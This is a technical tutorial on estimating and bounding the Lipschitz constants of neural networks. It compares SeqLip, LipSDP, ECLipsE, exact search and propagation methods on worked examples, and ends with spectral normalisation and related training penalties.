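The singular value decomposition shows where the product bound loses accuracy. It factors a matrix M as UΣVᵀ. U and V are orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first column of V is the input direction that M stretches most, and the first column of U is the direction of the resulting output.

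As the composition example in the first section showed, the product bound is too high unless the signal that one layer stretches most comes out in the direction that the next layer stretches most. The ReLUs between the layers can help align the two directions, but only by setting entries to zero, so they cannot rotate a signal freely.

In networks A and B, the two-unit networks from the first section, the first layer sends its signal along (1, −1). The output layer of B is most sensitive along the same direction, so B can pass on all that the product bound allows. The output layer of A is most sensitive along (1, 1), at right angles to the signal. A can pass on at most half of the bound, and does so when one unit is off.

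### Deriving SeqLip

SeqLip takes this misalignment into account, one activation layer at a time. For a network with three weight matrices and two activation layers, the Jacobian is

M₃ diag(σ₂) M₂ diag(σ₁) M₁.

Maximising its norm over σ₁ and σ₂ together would give a bound, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the total number of units. Scaman and Virmaux instead split the middle matrix between its two neighbours. They replace each M_k with U_kΣ_kV_kᵀ and write Σ₂ as the product of two square roots, Σ₂^½ · Σ₂^½. The Jacobian becomes

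U₃ · [Σ₃V₃ᵀ diag(σ₂) U₂Σ₂^½] · [Σ₂^½V₂ᵀ diag(σ₁) U₁Σ₁] · V₁ᵀ.

The outer matrices U₃ and V₁ᵀ preserve lengths, so they do not affect the norm. The norm of what remains is at most the product of the norms of the two brackets, and each bracket contains only one activation pattern. SeqLip maximises each bracket separately and multiplies the results. For K weight matrices, the bound is

∏ max ‖S_{k+1} V_{k+1}ᵀ diag(σ_k) U_k S_k‖, for k = 1 to K − 1,

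where each maximum is over σ_k. S_k is Σ_k for the first and last matrices and Σ_k^½ for the others. (The formula printed in the 2018 paper has σ_{k+1} in place of σ_k, which is a slip in the indices.)

SeqLip never exceeds the product bound, because deleting entries never lengthens a vector and the square roots multiply to give the full layer norms. The derivation also works for any activation function whose slope lies between 0 and 1.

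Nine activation layers of 20 units have 2¹⁸⁰ (about 10⁵⁴) joint patterns, but searching one layer at a time means checking only 9 × 2²⁰ (about 9.4 million) patterns.

### SeqLip for networks A and B

With only two weight matrices there is nothing to split, so SeqLip is the largest norm of M₂ diag(σ) M₁ over all patterns. This is the same quantity as Wang and colleagues' formal constant. Networks A and B have just four patterns each:

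| First unit | Second unit | Inputs that produce the pattern | Slope of A | Slope of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x > 0 | 1 | 1 |
| off | on | x < 0 | −1 | 1 |
| on | on | none | 0 | 2 |
| off | off | only x = 0 | 0 | 0 |

SeqLip is 1 for network A, which is the true constant and half the product bound. For network B it is 2, which equals the product bound and is twice the true constant. The excess comes entirely from the third row, where both units are on. This is impossible in B because x and −x cannot both be positive.

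Like the product bound, SeqLip ignores biases. It therefore cannot rule out that pattern, which becomes possible with the small bias added to network B earlier.

Splitting a deeper network introduces another source of error. Suppose network A has an extra layer after its two units, with the identity matrix as its weights, followed by another ReLU. The values entering this layer are never negative, so the layer leaves them unchanged and the network still computes |x|. But SeqLip rises from 1 to 2 because the first layer and the output layer now belong to different brackets. Each bracket has a maximum of √2, and neither accounts for the misalignment between the two layers.

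### The factor of 1/π

The identity matrix is an unfavourable case because it stretches all directions equally. SeqLip gains most when each matrix stretches one direction much more than all the others. If the second singular value of every matrix is negligible, each bracket reduces to the product bound's share multiplied by an alignment factor,

max |Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢ|, over all patterns σ,

where u is the direction in which the signal leaves one layer and v is the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive. Both have length 1, so the factor is at most 1. The best pattern keeps either all the units with positive products uᵢvᵢ or all those with negative products, whichever gives the larger total.

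Scaman and Virmaux calculate this factor for random directions. In a layer with n units, each entry of u and v behaves like a standard normal number divided by √n. The average absolute value of a standard normal number is √(2/π), so the absolute values of the n products of matching entries add up to about 2/π. Positive and negative products each contribute half of this sum, so the alignment factor is about 1/π, or 0.32, and approaches this value as the layer widens.

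If every unit stayed on, the positive and negative products would almost cancel, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. Choosing the worst pattern raises the alignment from nearly 0 to 0.32, still well below the product bound's value of 1. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers between them, so SeqLip would be π⁴, or about 97, times smaller than the product bound.

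This calculation requires wide layers, independent random directions and a dominant first singular value. The last condition is demanding. Scaman and Virmaux also prove a bound that includes the ratio of the second singular value to the first. If that ratio is 0.1 in every layer, the guaranteed factor per activation layer is 0.54 instead of 0.32. With random directions, the bound no longer guarantees any improvement once the ratio exceeds about 0.4.

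They tested the prediction on artificial networks with 100 units per layer and random orthogonal matrices for U and V. They set the first singular value of each layer to 1 and all the others to a chosen ratio, so the product bound was always 1. The SeqLip estimate fell as they added layers, and for small ratios it closely matched the predicted powers of 1/π.

### Results on trained networks

The gain was smaller on trained networks. In the first experiment, Scaman and Virmaux drew a random smooth function of two variables and sampled 15,000 points from it. They trained ReLU networks of different depths, with 20 units per hidden layer, to reproduce the function. Because the networks had only two inputs, Scaman and Virmaux could estimate the true constant by computing the gradient norm across a fine grid.

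They also trained networks made only of convolutions and ReLUs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The inputs have too many dimensions for a grid, so the comparison uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local maximum. The layers were too large for an exhaustive search over patterns, so the SeqLip values come from an approximate version called greedy SeqLip.

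| Network | Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Best lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| Synthetic data | 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| Synthetic data | 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| Synthetic data | 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| MNIST | 4 | 174 | 86 (greedy) | 25.5 |
| MNIST | 5 | 790 | 335 (greedy) | 22.2 |
| MNIST | 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 (greedy) | 43.6 |
| MNIST | 10 | 4.5 million | 820,000 (greedy) | 107.8 |

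SeqLip's advantage over the product bound grows with depth. On the synthetic data, it is 1.5 times smaller at four layers and 7.8 times smaller at ten. In the ideal case, the nine activation layers of the ten-layer network would make it π⁹, or about 30,000, times smaller. The observed gain corresponds to a factor of about 0.8 per activation layer, compared with 0.32 in the ideal case.

As depth increases, SeqLip's remaining error grows faster than its gain. SeqLip is about 3 times the grid value at four layers and 144 times at ten. Like any sampled estimate, the grid value is a lower bound, but in two dimensions it is probably close to the true constant.

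The MNIST lower bounds are less reliable because they come from annealing. On the ten-layer synthetic network, annealing found only 5.77 where the grid found 17.1, and Scaman and Virmaux think the MNIST values are probably too low as well. Some of the apparent 7,600-fold gap at ten layers may therefore be due to annealing missing larger values.

For AlexNet, AutoLip gives 36.2 million and greedy SeqLip gives 5.45 million, which is lower by a factor of 6.6. Scaman and Virmaux describe both numbers as extremely large and leave open how close they are to the true constant. One NeurIPS reviewer of their paper thought the improvement modest, since AutoLip was likely too high by much more than a factor of ten. The synthetic results support this view. At ten layers, the product bound is about 1,100 times the grid value, and SeqLip reduces that bound by a factor of about 8.

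Jordan and Dimakis later compared several methods' estimates with exact constants. On their networks for telling ones from sevens, SeqLip's estimate was 2.2 times the exact value and the product bound was 3.1 times. On small networks with ten inputs, trained on synthetic data, the ratios were 2.0 and 11. The exact values were local constants under the ℓ∞ norm, while SeqLip estimates a global Euclidean one, so not all of the error comes from SeqLip's approximations.

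### Why greedy SeqLip is not a proven bound

Trying every pattern is feasible for layers of up to about 20 units, but the first layer of the MNIST networks has 4,608. For layers of this size, greedy SeqLip starts from some pattern and improves it by gradient ascent until no small change increases the norm. It also keeps only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix, because a full decomposition would take too much computation.

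SeqLip is an upper bound only if it finds the true maximum for each bracket, and gradient ascent may stop at a lower value. Consider a network with one input, three hidden units with first-layer weights 3, −2 and −2, and output weights of 1. It computes 3x for positive inputs and −4x for negative ones, so its Lipschitz constant is 4. Suppose the search starts with only the first unit on, where the slope is 3. Switching the first unit off reduces the slope to 0, and switching on either of the others reduces it to 1. The search therefore stops and returns 3, which is less than the true constant.

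Dropping singular values can also lower the result, because it removes rows and columns from each bracket, and the smaller matrix cannot have a larger norm than the original. Both shortcuts can therefore make the estimate too low to be a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis list SeqLip in their comparison as a heuristic rather than an upper bound.

On the synthetic networks, the greedy search came within 0.01% of the exhaustive one, which suggests that gradient ascent usually finds a good pattern in small layers. But a layer with 20 units has at most 20 singular values, so the comparison could not test the effect of keeping only 200. SeqLip's formula also has no term for the max-pooling layers between AlexNet's convolutions. The greedy value of 5.45 million for AlexNet is an estimate and cannot support a certificate.

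## Tighter bounds for a trained network

SeqLip improves on the product bound, but for wide layers it gives only an estimate. Later methods relax the problem to get a guaranteed upper bound or, for small networks, compute the exact Lipschitz constant. Which method to use depends on the size of the network, the norm, whether the bound must hold everywhere or only near certain inputs, and whether it must be proven.

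### LipSDP for one hidden layer

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced LipSDP in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. The method replaces the search over activation patterns with a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that constrains the signs of a matrix's eigenvalues. Standard solvers find the program's global optimum in polynomial time.

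Take a network f(x) = M₂ relu(M₁x + b) and two inputs that differ by d. The inputs to the hidden units then differ by v = M₁d, because the bias cancels. Let z be the resulting change in the units' outputs. A ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and never by more, so

zᵢ(vᵢ − zᵢ) ≥ 0 for every hidden unit i.

The network's output changes by M₂z. If ‖M₂z‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖² for every d and z that satisfy these constraints, √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. LipSDP gives each constraint a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for weights and a ρ such that

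ρ‖d‖² − ‖M₂z‖² ≥ 2 Σ λᵢzᵢ(vᵢ − zᵢ) for all vectors d and z.

For any change the network can produce, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the left-hand side is too, which is the bound. The inequality must also hold for vectors that no network could produce, which is stricter than necessary but turns the problem into a condition on a single matrix. If T is the diagonal matrix of the weights, the matrix with block rows (−ρI, M₁ᵀT) and (TM₁, M₂ᵀM₂ − 2T) must have no positive eigenvalues. Its entries are linear in ρ and the weights, so a semidefinite program can find the smallest ρ that meets this condition.

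The same derivation works for other activation functions. If the slope always lies between α and β, the constraint becomes (zᵢ − αvᵢ)(βvᵢ − zᵢ) ≥ 0.

### LipSDP for networks A and B

In both networks, the first-layer weights are 1 and −1, so an input change d changes the inputs of the two units by d and −d. Network A adds the units' outputs. With both weights and ρ equal to 1, the two sides of the LipSDP inequality differ by a square:

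d² − (z₁ + z₂)² = 2[z₁(d − z₁) + z₂(−d − z₂)] + (d − z₁ + z₂)².

The inequality therefore holds, and LipSDP gives the true constant of 1. Network B subtracts the outputs. With both weights equal to 2 and ρ = 4,

4d² − (z₁ − z₂)² = 4[z₁(d − z₁) + z₂(−d − z₂)] + (2d − z₁ + z₂)² + 2(z₁ + z₂)²,

so the bound is √4 = 2. No other weights can lower it. The LipSDP matrix contains no biases, so the bound must also cover the version of B with a small bias, whose true constant is 2.

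### Deeper networks

For a network with several hidden layers, LipSDP applies the same constraint to every unit and combines the constraints in one large matrix. LipSDP-Neuron uses a separate weight for each unit, while LipSDP-Layer uses one weight per layer, which makes it faster but looser. A third variant, LipSDP-Network, adds constraints on pairs of units.

On a nine-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 units and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues split deeper networks into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds. With this method, LipSDP-Neuron took 708 seconds for 500 hidden layers of 100 units, and LipSDP-Layer took 216 seconds. The product is a valid bound, but it does not account for misalignment between one piece and the next.

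On MNIST classifiers with five hidden layers, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip. Fazlyab and colleagues say that LipSDP-Neuron's bounds almost equal the true constants, but they compare the bounds with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they call a naive lower bound. This is the norm of the Jacobian when every unit is on, and there may be no input that turns every unit on. For network B, this norm is 2, twice the true constant.

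The comparison shows that LipSDP's bounds on these classifiers are at most slightly looser than those of any other method that ignores biases. Such a method must allow for every activation pattern, including the one with all units on, because some choice of biases would produce it.

### The invalid variant

LipSDP-Network was supposed to be the most accurate of the three. It assumes that the slope limits also apply to the difference between two units:

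(zᵢ − zⱼ)((vᵢ − vⱼ) − (zᵢ − zⱼ)) ≥ 0.

*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is false. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 1. The first input rises by 0.5 more than the second, but the first output stays at 0 while the second rises by 1. The left-hand side is then −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5.

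They also built a small network for which the variant fails completely. Its two tanh units receive −x − 1 and −x + 1, and the output layer subtracts one from the other. The network's output closely follows a cosine between −π/2 and π/2, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. But any change in x changes both units' inputs equally, so the pair constraint requires their outputs to change equally. The network's output would then never change, so LipSDP-Network accepts any positive number as a bound. In reality, the units' outputs change by different amounts because the biases place them at points on the tanh curve with different slopes.

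LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer do not use pair constraints, so their guarantees remain valid. The error also appears in practice. In one test reported in *ExLipBaB* (2026), a paper on exact computation, LipSDP-Network returned a value below the true constant, and the other two variants failed to converge.

### Splitting the problem layer by layer

Each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours, so most of the large LipSDP matrix is zero. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, used this sparsity to replace the single large condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones. Their method's parameter τ is meant to tighten the bound by adding pair constraints, but according to *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024), only τ = 0 is valid.

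ECLipsE itself works through the network one layer at a time. For a ReLU network with weight matrices M₁ to M_K, it starts with P₀ = I and computes

P_k = Λ_k − ¼ Λ_k M_k P_{k−1}⁻¹ M_kᵀ Λ_k

for each hidden layer, where Λ_k is a diagonal matrix of weights. P_k carries forward everything that later layers need from the first k layers. If every P_k has only positive eigenvalues, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of M_K P_{K−1}⁻¹ M_Kᵀ is a Lipschitz bound.

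This decomposition is exact, but choosing the Λ_k one layer at a time instead of all together loosens the bound. ECLipsE finds each Λ_k by solving a small semidefinite program that includes the next layer's weight matrix. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, leaves out this matrix and sets every diagonal entry of Λ_k to 2 divided by the spectral norm of M_k P_{k−1}⁻¹ M_kᵀ.

For networks A and B, this formula gives a weight of 1. P₁ then leaves the direction (1, 1) unchanged and halves the direction (1, −1). The output weights of A lie along (1, 1), so the squared bound is their squared length, 2. The output weights of B lie along (1, −1), so inverting P₁ doubles the squared bound to 4.

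The table adds the version of A with an identity layer and a second ReLU, which still computes |x|:

| Method | Network A | Network B | A with an extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SeqLip | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.41 | 2 | 1.63 |
| ECLipsE | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| LipSDP | 1 | 2 | 1.30 |
| True constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With one hidden layer, ECLipsE has only one set of weights to choose, so it gives the same bound as LipSDP. The two bounds differ here because this network has an extra layer. This example also shows that LipSDP can be loose even when biases play no part, since no activation pattern of the network, reachable or not, has a slope above 1.

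ECLipsE is much faster than LipSDP for deep networks. In Xu and Sivaranjani's analysis, doubling the number of layers multiplies LipSDP's computation by 16 but only doubles ECLipsE's. Doubling the width multiplies the computation by 16 for both methods and by 8 for ECLipsE-Fast.

Their tests on networks with random weights agree with this. With 80 units per layer and a 15-minute limit, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50, while the times for both new methods grew linearly with depth. The new methods' bounds stayed very close to those of the corresponding LipSDP variants. On 50-layer networks, ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit at 300 units per layer, while ECLipsE-Fast took 15.63 seconds at 1,000.

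Xu and Sivaranjani also tested LipDiff, which reformulates the semidefinite program so that ordinary deep learning software can optimise it. On moderately sized networks, it returned values 10 to 100 times the product bound.

On three-layer MNIST classifiers with 100 to 400 neurons, all the LipSDP and ECLipsE variants gave very similar bounds, so ECLipsE-Fast is the sensible first choice for shallow networks like these. The deep-network results are less informative about how tight the bounds are on real models, because those networks had random weights and training can align layers in ways that random weights do not.

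*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses bounds of this kind to analyse control systems that contain neural networks. It notes that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth, and that newer variants often give tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast.

### Bounds for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms

LipSDP and ECLipsE measure changes by Euclidean length. Their bounds must be multiplied by √n to cover ℓ∞ changes to n inputs, because changing every input by r gives a change of ℓ∞ size r but Euclidean length √n · r. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, a bound of 10 becomes 280.

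*Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) avoids this conversion. Its simplest bound, K₃, replaces every weight with its absolute value, multiplies the weight matrices together and takes the norm of the result. K₃ is never larger than the product bound in the same norm. For the ℓ∞ norm, computing it takes one forward pass, because passing a vector of ones through the absolute weights gives the row sums of the product.

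K₃ can be much smaller than the product bound. In the first section's composition example, where the second layer undoes the first, the product bound is 4 and K₃ is 1, which is the true constant. But K₃ does not account for cancellation between positive and negative weights, so it is 2 for network A.

An earlier method by Combettes and Pesquet does use cancellation. It writes each activation's slope as ½(1 + e), where e lies between −1 and 1, and expands the Jacobian into a sum. With one hidden layer, the resulting bound is

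½(‖M₂M₁‖ + ‖M₂‖ · ‖M₁‖).

This gives ½(0 + 2) = 1 for network A, ½(2 + 2) = 2 for network B, and 1.5 for A with the extra layer. Each hidden layer doubles the number of terms, and in Xu and Sivaranjani's tests the method did not produce a bound within 15 minutes for networks with more than 20 layers. On smaller networks, it gave the most accurate bounds of the methods they compared.

Pintore and Després combine the two ideas in a bound they call K₄, which takes absolute values only after multiplying neighbouring weight matrices. They prove that, in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, K₄ is never larger than K₃ or the Combettes–Pesquet bound. K₄ was exact for one test network whose Lipschitz constant they knew in advance, but its number of terms doubles with each hidden layer.

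Latorre, Rolland and Cevher introduced LiPopt, another option for the ℓ∞ norm, in 2020. It treats the gradient's norm as a polynomial in the activations' slopes and a direction y. For networks A and B, the polynomials are y(s₁ − s₂) and y(s₁ + s₂), where y lies between −1 and 1 and the slopes s₁ and s₂ lie between 0 and 1. Their maxima are 1 and 2.

Finding the maximum exactly is intractable for large networks, so LiPopt solves an easier problem whose answer is at least as large. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes one version that writes the problem with quadratic expressions and then relaxes it to a semidefinite program. Like LipSDP, LiPopt cannot give a bound below 2 for network B if the slopes may vary independently.

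### Exact search for small networks

Getting the right answer for network B requires checking which activation patterns some input can produce. LipMIP, Jordan and Dimakis's exact method, does this with a mixed-integer program, which combines ordinary variables with variables restricted to whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a switch a that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If the unit's input v lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints

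l(1 − a) ≤ v ≤ u · a

force v to be at least 0 when the switch is on and at most 0 when it is off. The solver then looks for the largest gradient norm over all combinations of inputs and switches that satisfy the constraints.

For network A, the answer is 1. For network B, both switches can be on only at x = 0, because x and −x must both be at least 0. The constraints as written allow this point, where the formula gives a slope of 2. Excluding such ties, which almost no trained network has, gives the correct constant of 1.

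Branch-and-bound methods reach the exact constant in another way. They divide the problem into pieces, compute an upper bound for each piece and discard any piece whose bound is below a value already found elsewhere. They then subdivide the remaining pieces. ExLipBaB applies this approach to networks made of straight-line segments, including those with GroupSort, an activation that sorts its inputs within small groups. For one GroupSort network with fewer than 50 hidden units, the results depended on the input region:

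| Range of each input | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40.4 s |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| Unrestricted | 4.23 | 6 min |

Calculating the constant over the smallest region took about one-seventieth as long as the global calculation and gave a value about a fifth lower. *ExLipBaB* therefore suggests that exact local constants may be feasible to calculate for relatively complex networks if the region is small enough.

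### Local bounds by propagation

Interval propagation gives a local upper bound without an exact search. It starts with the range of each input and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. A ReLU's slope is 1 if its input is always positive in the region and 0 if its input is always negative. Otherwise, the slope is bounded between 0 and 1. A second pass combines these slope ranges with the weights to bound the Jacobian.

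When x is between 1 and 2, the first unit of network B is always on and the second is always off, so the local bound is exactly 1. When x is between −1 and 1, the slopes of both units are uncertain, so the bound is 2. Splitting this interval at zero fixes both units on each half and reduces the bound to 1.

Interval bounds become loose when two quantities depend on the same input. Suppose two hidden units both output x, for x between 0 and 1, and a later unit receives their difference minus 0.5. The later unit's input is always −0.5, so it is never on. Interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as unrelated and gives the range −1.5 to 0.5, which would allow the unit to be on.

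Linear relaxation avoids this error by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers, so the two copies of x cancel. If a ReLU may switch within the region, the method bounds it with one straight line above its graph and one below. Shi and colleagues used linear relaxation in 2022 to bound local Lipschitz constants under the ℓ∞ norm. It can also be combined with branch and bound.

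For the Euclidean norm, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) adds local slope ranges to the semidefinite approach. It first bounds how quickly each hidden unit's input can change. If a unit's input is 2 at the centre of a ball of radius 0.5 and changes at a rate of at most 3, it stays between 0.5 and 3.5. The unit is therefore on throughout the ball, and its slope range shrinks from [0, 1] to [1, 1].

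When α and β are equal, the slope constraint becomes −(zᵢ − αvᵢ)² ≥ 0, which holds only if zᵢ = αvᵢ. In a region so small that no ReLU switches, this is true of every unit, so the constraints are exact. This fits Xu and Sivaranjani's finding that their bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian at the centre as the region shrinks. The computation their method needs grows linearly with depth, and one version uses formulas throughout instead of semidefinite programs.

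### Lower estimates and the bracket

An upper bound alone doesn't show how loose it is. A lower bound for the same norm and region helps, because the true constant must lie between the two. If the upper bound is five times the lower one, a better method can tighten it by at most a factor of five.

Sampling Jacobian norms is the simplest way to find a lower bound, but a directed search may find larger values. Luo and colleagues use the Adam optimiser to move an input towards larger gradient norms. This requires a function with second derivatives. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian is constant within each linear region, so the gradient of its norm is zero there and the optimiser cannot use it to choose a direction.

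Searching over pairs of inputs avoids this problem. For any pair, the ratio of output change to input change is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and this ratio usually varies as the inputs move. An adversarial attack can supply a pair. If a perturbation of length 0.5 changes the scores by 3, the Lipschitz constant is at least 6.

CLEVER, the statistical method from the first section, fits a distribution to the largest gradient norm from each of many batches and uses the distribution's upper endpoint as its estimate. The estimate can help rank large networks, but it may be above or below the true local constant, so a bracket needs the largest sampled gradient norm as its lower end.

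*Ergodic Trajectory Design by Learned Pushforward Maps* (2026) reports a product bound 10 to 40 times the sampled estimate for a network that helps to generate trajectories. The paper's error guarantee grows exponentially with the Lipschitz bound, and inserting the product bound gives an error on the order of 10⁴⁴. In an exponential guarantee like this one, overestimating a constant of 10 as 100 would raise the error multiplier from about 22,000 to about 10⁴³.

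The sampled estimate in that study varied by at most 7% across ten random seeds, so it is repeatable, but every run could miss the same steep region. We can't tell from the sampled estimate and the LipSDP bound alone which is closer to the true constant. For network B, sampling gives 1 and LipSDP gives 2, and the true constant is 1. Adding the small bias raises the true constant to 2, but sampling will usually still give 1 and LipSDP still gives 2.

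### Choosing a method

The product bound and a sampled lower bound are quick to compute, so they are a sensible first step. If they are close, a slower method can tighten the upper bound only slightly. If they are far apart, ECLipsE-Fast is a good next step for a fully connected network under the Euclidean norm. LipSDP-Neuron may be worth the extra computation if the network is small. Exact search is realistic for a few dozen hidden units, or for more if the region is small.

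A local bound is often better for certifying individual predictions, but a global bound requires only one calculation for the whole test set.

Tight bounds are still hard to compute for large image classifiers. Fazlyab and colleagues and Xu and Sivaranjani both suggest treating a convolution as a large fully connected layer. But a convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 56 × 56 image has about 200,000 units, while the widest network that ECLipsE-Fast handled in Xu and Sivaranjani's tests had 1,000 units per layer. For large image classifiers, the product bound is often the only practical guarantee that holds for all inputs.

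In the table, "upper" and "lower" mean proven upper and lower bounds. Times come from different computers, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Method | Norm | Scope | Guarantee | Typical cost and largest network reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | any | global | upper | one norm per layer; ResNet50 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | ℓ2 | global | upper | 735 s for one layer of 3,000 units; 708 s for 500 layers of 100 units, split into pieces |
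| LipSDP-Layer | ℓ2 | global | upper | 473 s and 216 s for the same networks |
| LipSDP-Network | ℓ2 | global | none | disproved |
| ECLipsE | ℓ2 | global | upper | one small semidefinite program per layer; over 30 min for 50 layers of 300 units |
| ECLipsE-Fast | ℓ2 | global | upper | 15.6 s for 50 layers of 1,000 units |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | ℓ2 | local | upper | grows linearly with depth |
| Combettes–Pesquet | any | global | upper | doubles with each hidden layer; up to 20 layers of 80 units in 15 min |
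| K₃ | ℓ1, ℓ∞ | global | upper | one pass with absolute weights for ℓ∞ |
| LiPopt | ℓ∞ | global or local | upper | one large relaxed polynomial problem |
| Interval or linear propagation | mainly ℓ∞ | local | upper | a few passes per region, more with splitting |
| LipMIP | ℓ1, ℓ∞ | local | exact | 69 s on average for 60 ReLUs |
| ExLipBaB | ℓ2 | global or local | exact | 5 s to 6 min for fewer than 50 hidden units |
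| Sampling or search | any | global or local | lower | one Jacobian or pair of outputs per sample; ResNet50 |
| CLEVER | any | local | none | many gradients per input |

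## Penalties and weight normalisation during training

Ordinary training does little to keep a network's Lipschitz bound small. Luo (2025) models training mathematically in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* and finds that the bound keeps growing even near convergence. The methods in this section add a penalty to the training loss or adjust the weights at each step, and leave the architecture mostly unchanged. Most of them control each layer's norm separately, which also controls the product bound.

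### Penalising the spectral norm

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, add this term to the loss:

(λ/2) Σ σ(W)², over all weight matrices W,

where σ(W) is the spectral norm and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For one layer, the gradient of this term is λσuvᵀ. Here v is the input direction that W stretches most and u is the direction of the resulting output, both of length 1. A small step against this gradient lowers the largest singular value and leaves the others unchanged. Weight decay, the standard penalty on the sum of squared weights, shrinks every singular value, so it also weakens signals that have no effect on the spectral norm.

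Power iteration gives σ, u and v. The weights change little between training steps, so Yoshida and Miyato reuse the previous v and find that one iteration per step is enough. For a fully connected layer, each iteration requires two matrix–vector products.

They tested the penalty on DenseNet, an image classifier, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With batches of 4,096 images, test accuracy was 69.7% with the penalty, 67.1% with weight decay and 63.9% with neither. With batches of 64, weight decay did slightly better than the penalty, at 71.8% compared with 70.9%.

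The penalty doesn't limit the norms, which settle where the penalty balances the rest of the loss, so any guarantee has to come from computing a bound after training. Gouk and colleagues also object that the penalty adds the layers' norms, while the bound multiplies them. Two layers with norms 4 and 0.25 incur a larger penalty than two layers with norm 1.5, even though their product is smaller (1 rather than 2.25). This matters less in a ReLU network, where doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights doesn't change the function. Training can therefore balance the norms, and once they are equal, a smaller sum means a smaller product.

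### Projection after each step

Gouk and colleagues impose a hard limit λ on each layer. After every training step, they replace W with

W / max(1, ‖W‖/λ).

This leaves W unchanged if its norm is within the limit λ and otherwise scales it down to that limit. A network with d such layers has a Lipschitz bound of λᵈ if the activations are 1-Lipschitz.

The method works for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms of a layer can be computed exactly in time proportional to its number of weights, so the limit holds exactly. For ℓ2, power iteration may underestimate the norm and leave W slightly above the limit. Batch normalisation needs the same projection, because its learned scale γ could otherwise undo the projection of W.

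Gouk and colleagues tuned λ for accuracy on new data rather than for certification. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the Euclidean version raised the accuracy of a VGG19 classifier from 88.4% to 89.0% without batch normalisation and from 90.5% to 93.3% with it.

### Spectral normalisation

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, developed their method for a pair of networks that train against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. If the discriminator separates the two perfectly, its gradient can vanish and the generator stops learning. To prevent this, they limit the discriminator's Lipschitz constant by using

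W / σ(W)

in place of W in every layer. Unlike projection, this also scales up a layer whose norm is below 1.

Training differentiates through the division by σ(W). If G is the gradient with respect to the normalised weights, the gradient with respect to W is (G − c·uvᵀ)/σ(W), where c is the sum of the entrywise products of G and the normalised weights. The second term acts like a spectral-norm penalty whose strength adapts to the data.

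Each update uses one step of power iteration. On CIFAR-10, training took about 10–20% longer than with weight normalisation, which only rescales the rows of W. The measured norms of the normalised layers stayed between about 1 and 1.05, so the limit of 1 holds only approximately.

Weight clipping, an earlier approach, forces every weight into a fixed range. *MaxGain* (2018) points out that this leaves the Lipschitz constant unknown, although the range implies a crude upper bound. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix with entries between −0.01 and 0.01 has spectral norm at most 1. It reaches 1 only if every entry is at its limit and all the rows are equal up to sign, in which case the layer's output depends on only one direction of its input. If the entries are at their limits but have random signs, the norm is about 0.2.

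Miyato and colleagues found that clipping concentrated the singular values of most layers in a few directions, while spectral normalisation spread them more evenly. On CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation achieved an inception score of 7.42 and clipping 6.41, where a higher score indicates better image quality.

### The Parseval penalty and Björck orthogonalisation

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, push every singular value towards 1, not only the largest. Their penalty is

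(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

which is zero when the columns of W are at right angles and have length 1. If W has more columns than rows, this is impossible, and the penalty is smallest when the rows have this property instead. After each training step, they take one step to reduce the penalty:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The step keeps the singular directions and changes each singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²), so values below 1 rise and values above 1 fall.

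With β = 1/2, this is the simplest form of Björck orthogonalisation, a 1971 method for finding the orthogonal matrix closest to a given one. Björck's method repeats the step until the matrix is orthogonal, but Cisse and colleagues apply it only once per training step, with β no larger than 0.0003, which lowers a singular value of 2 only to 1.9982. Over a whole training run, these small changes brought the singular values close to 1, but a guarantee still requires measuring the norms afterwards.

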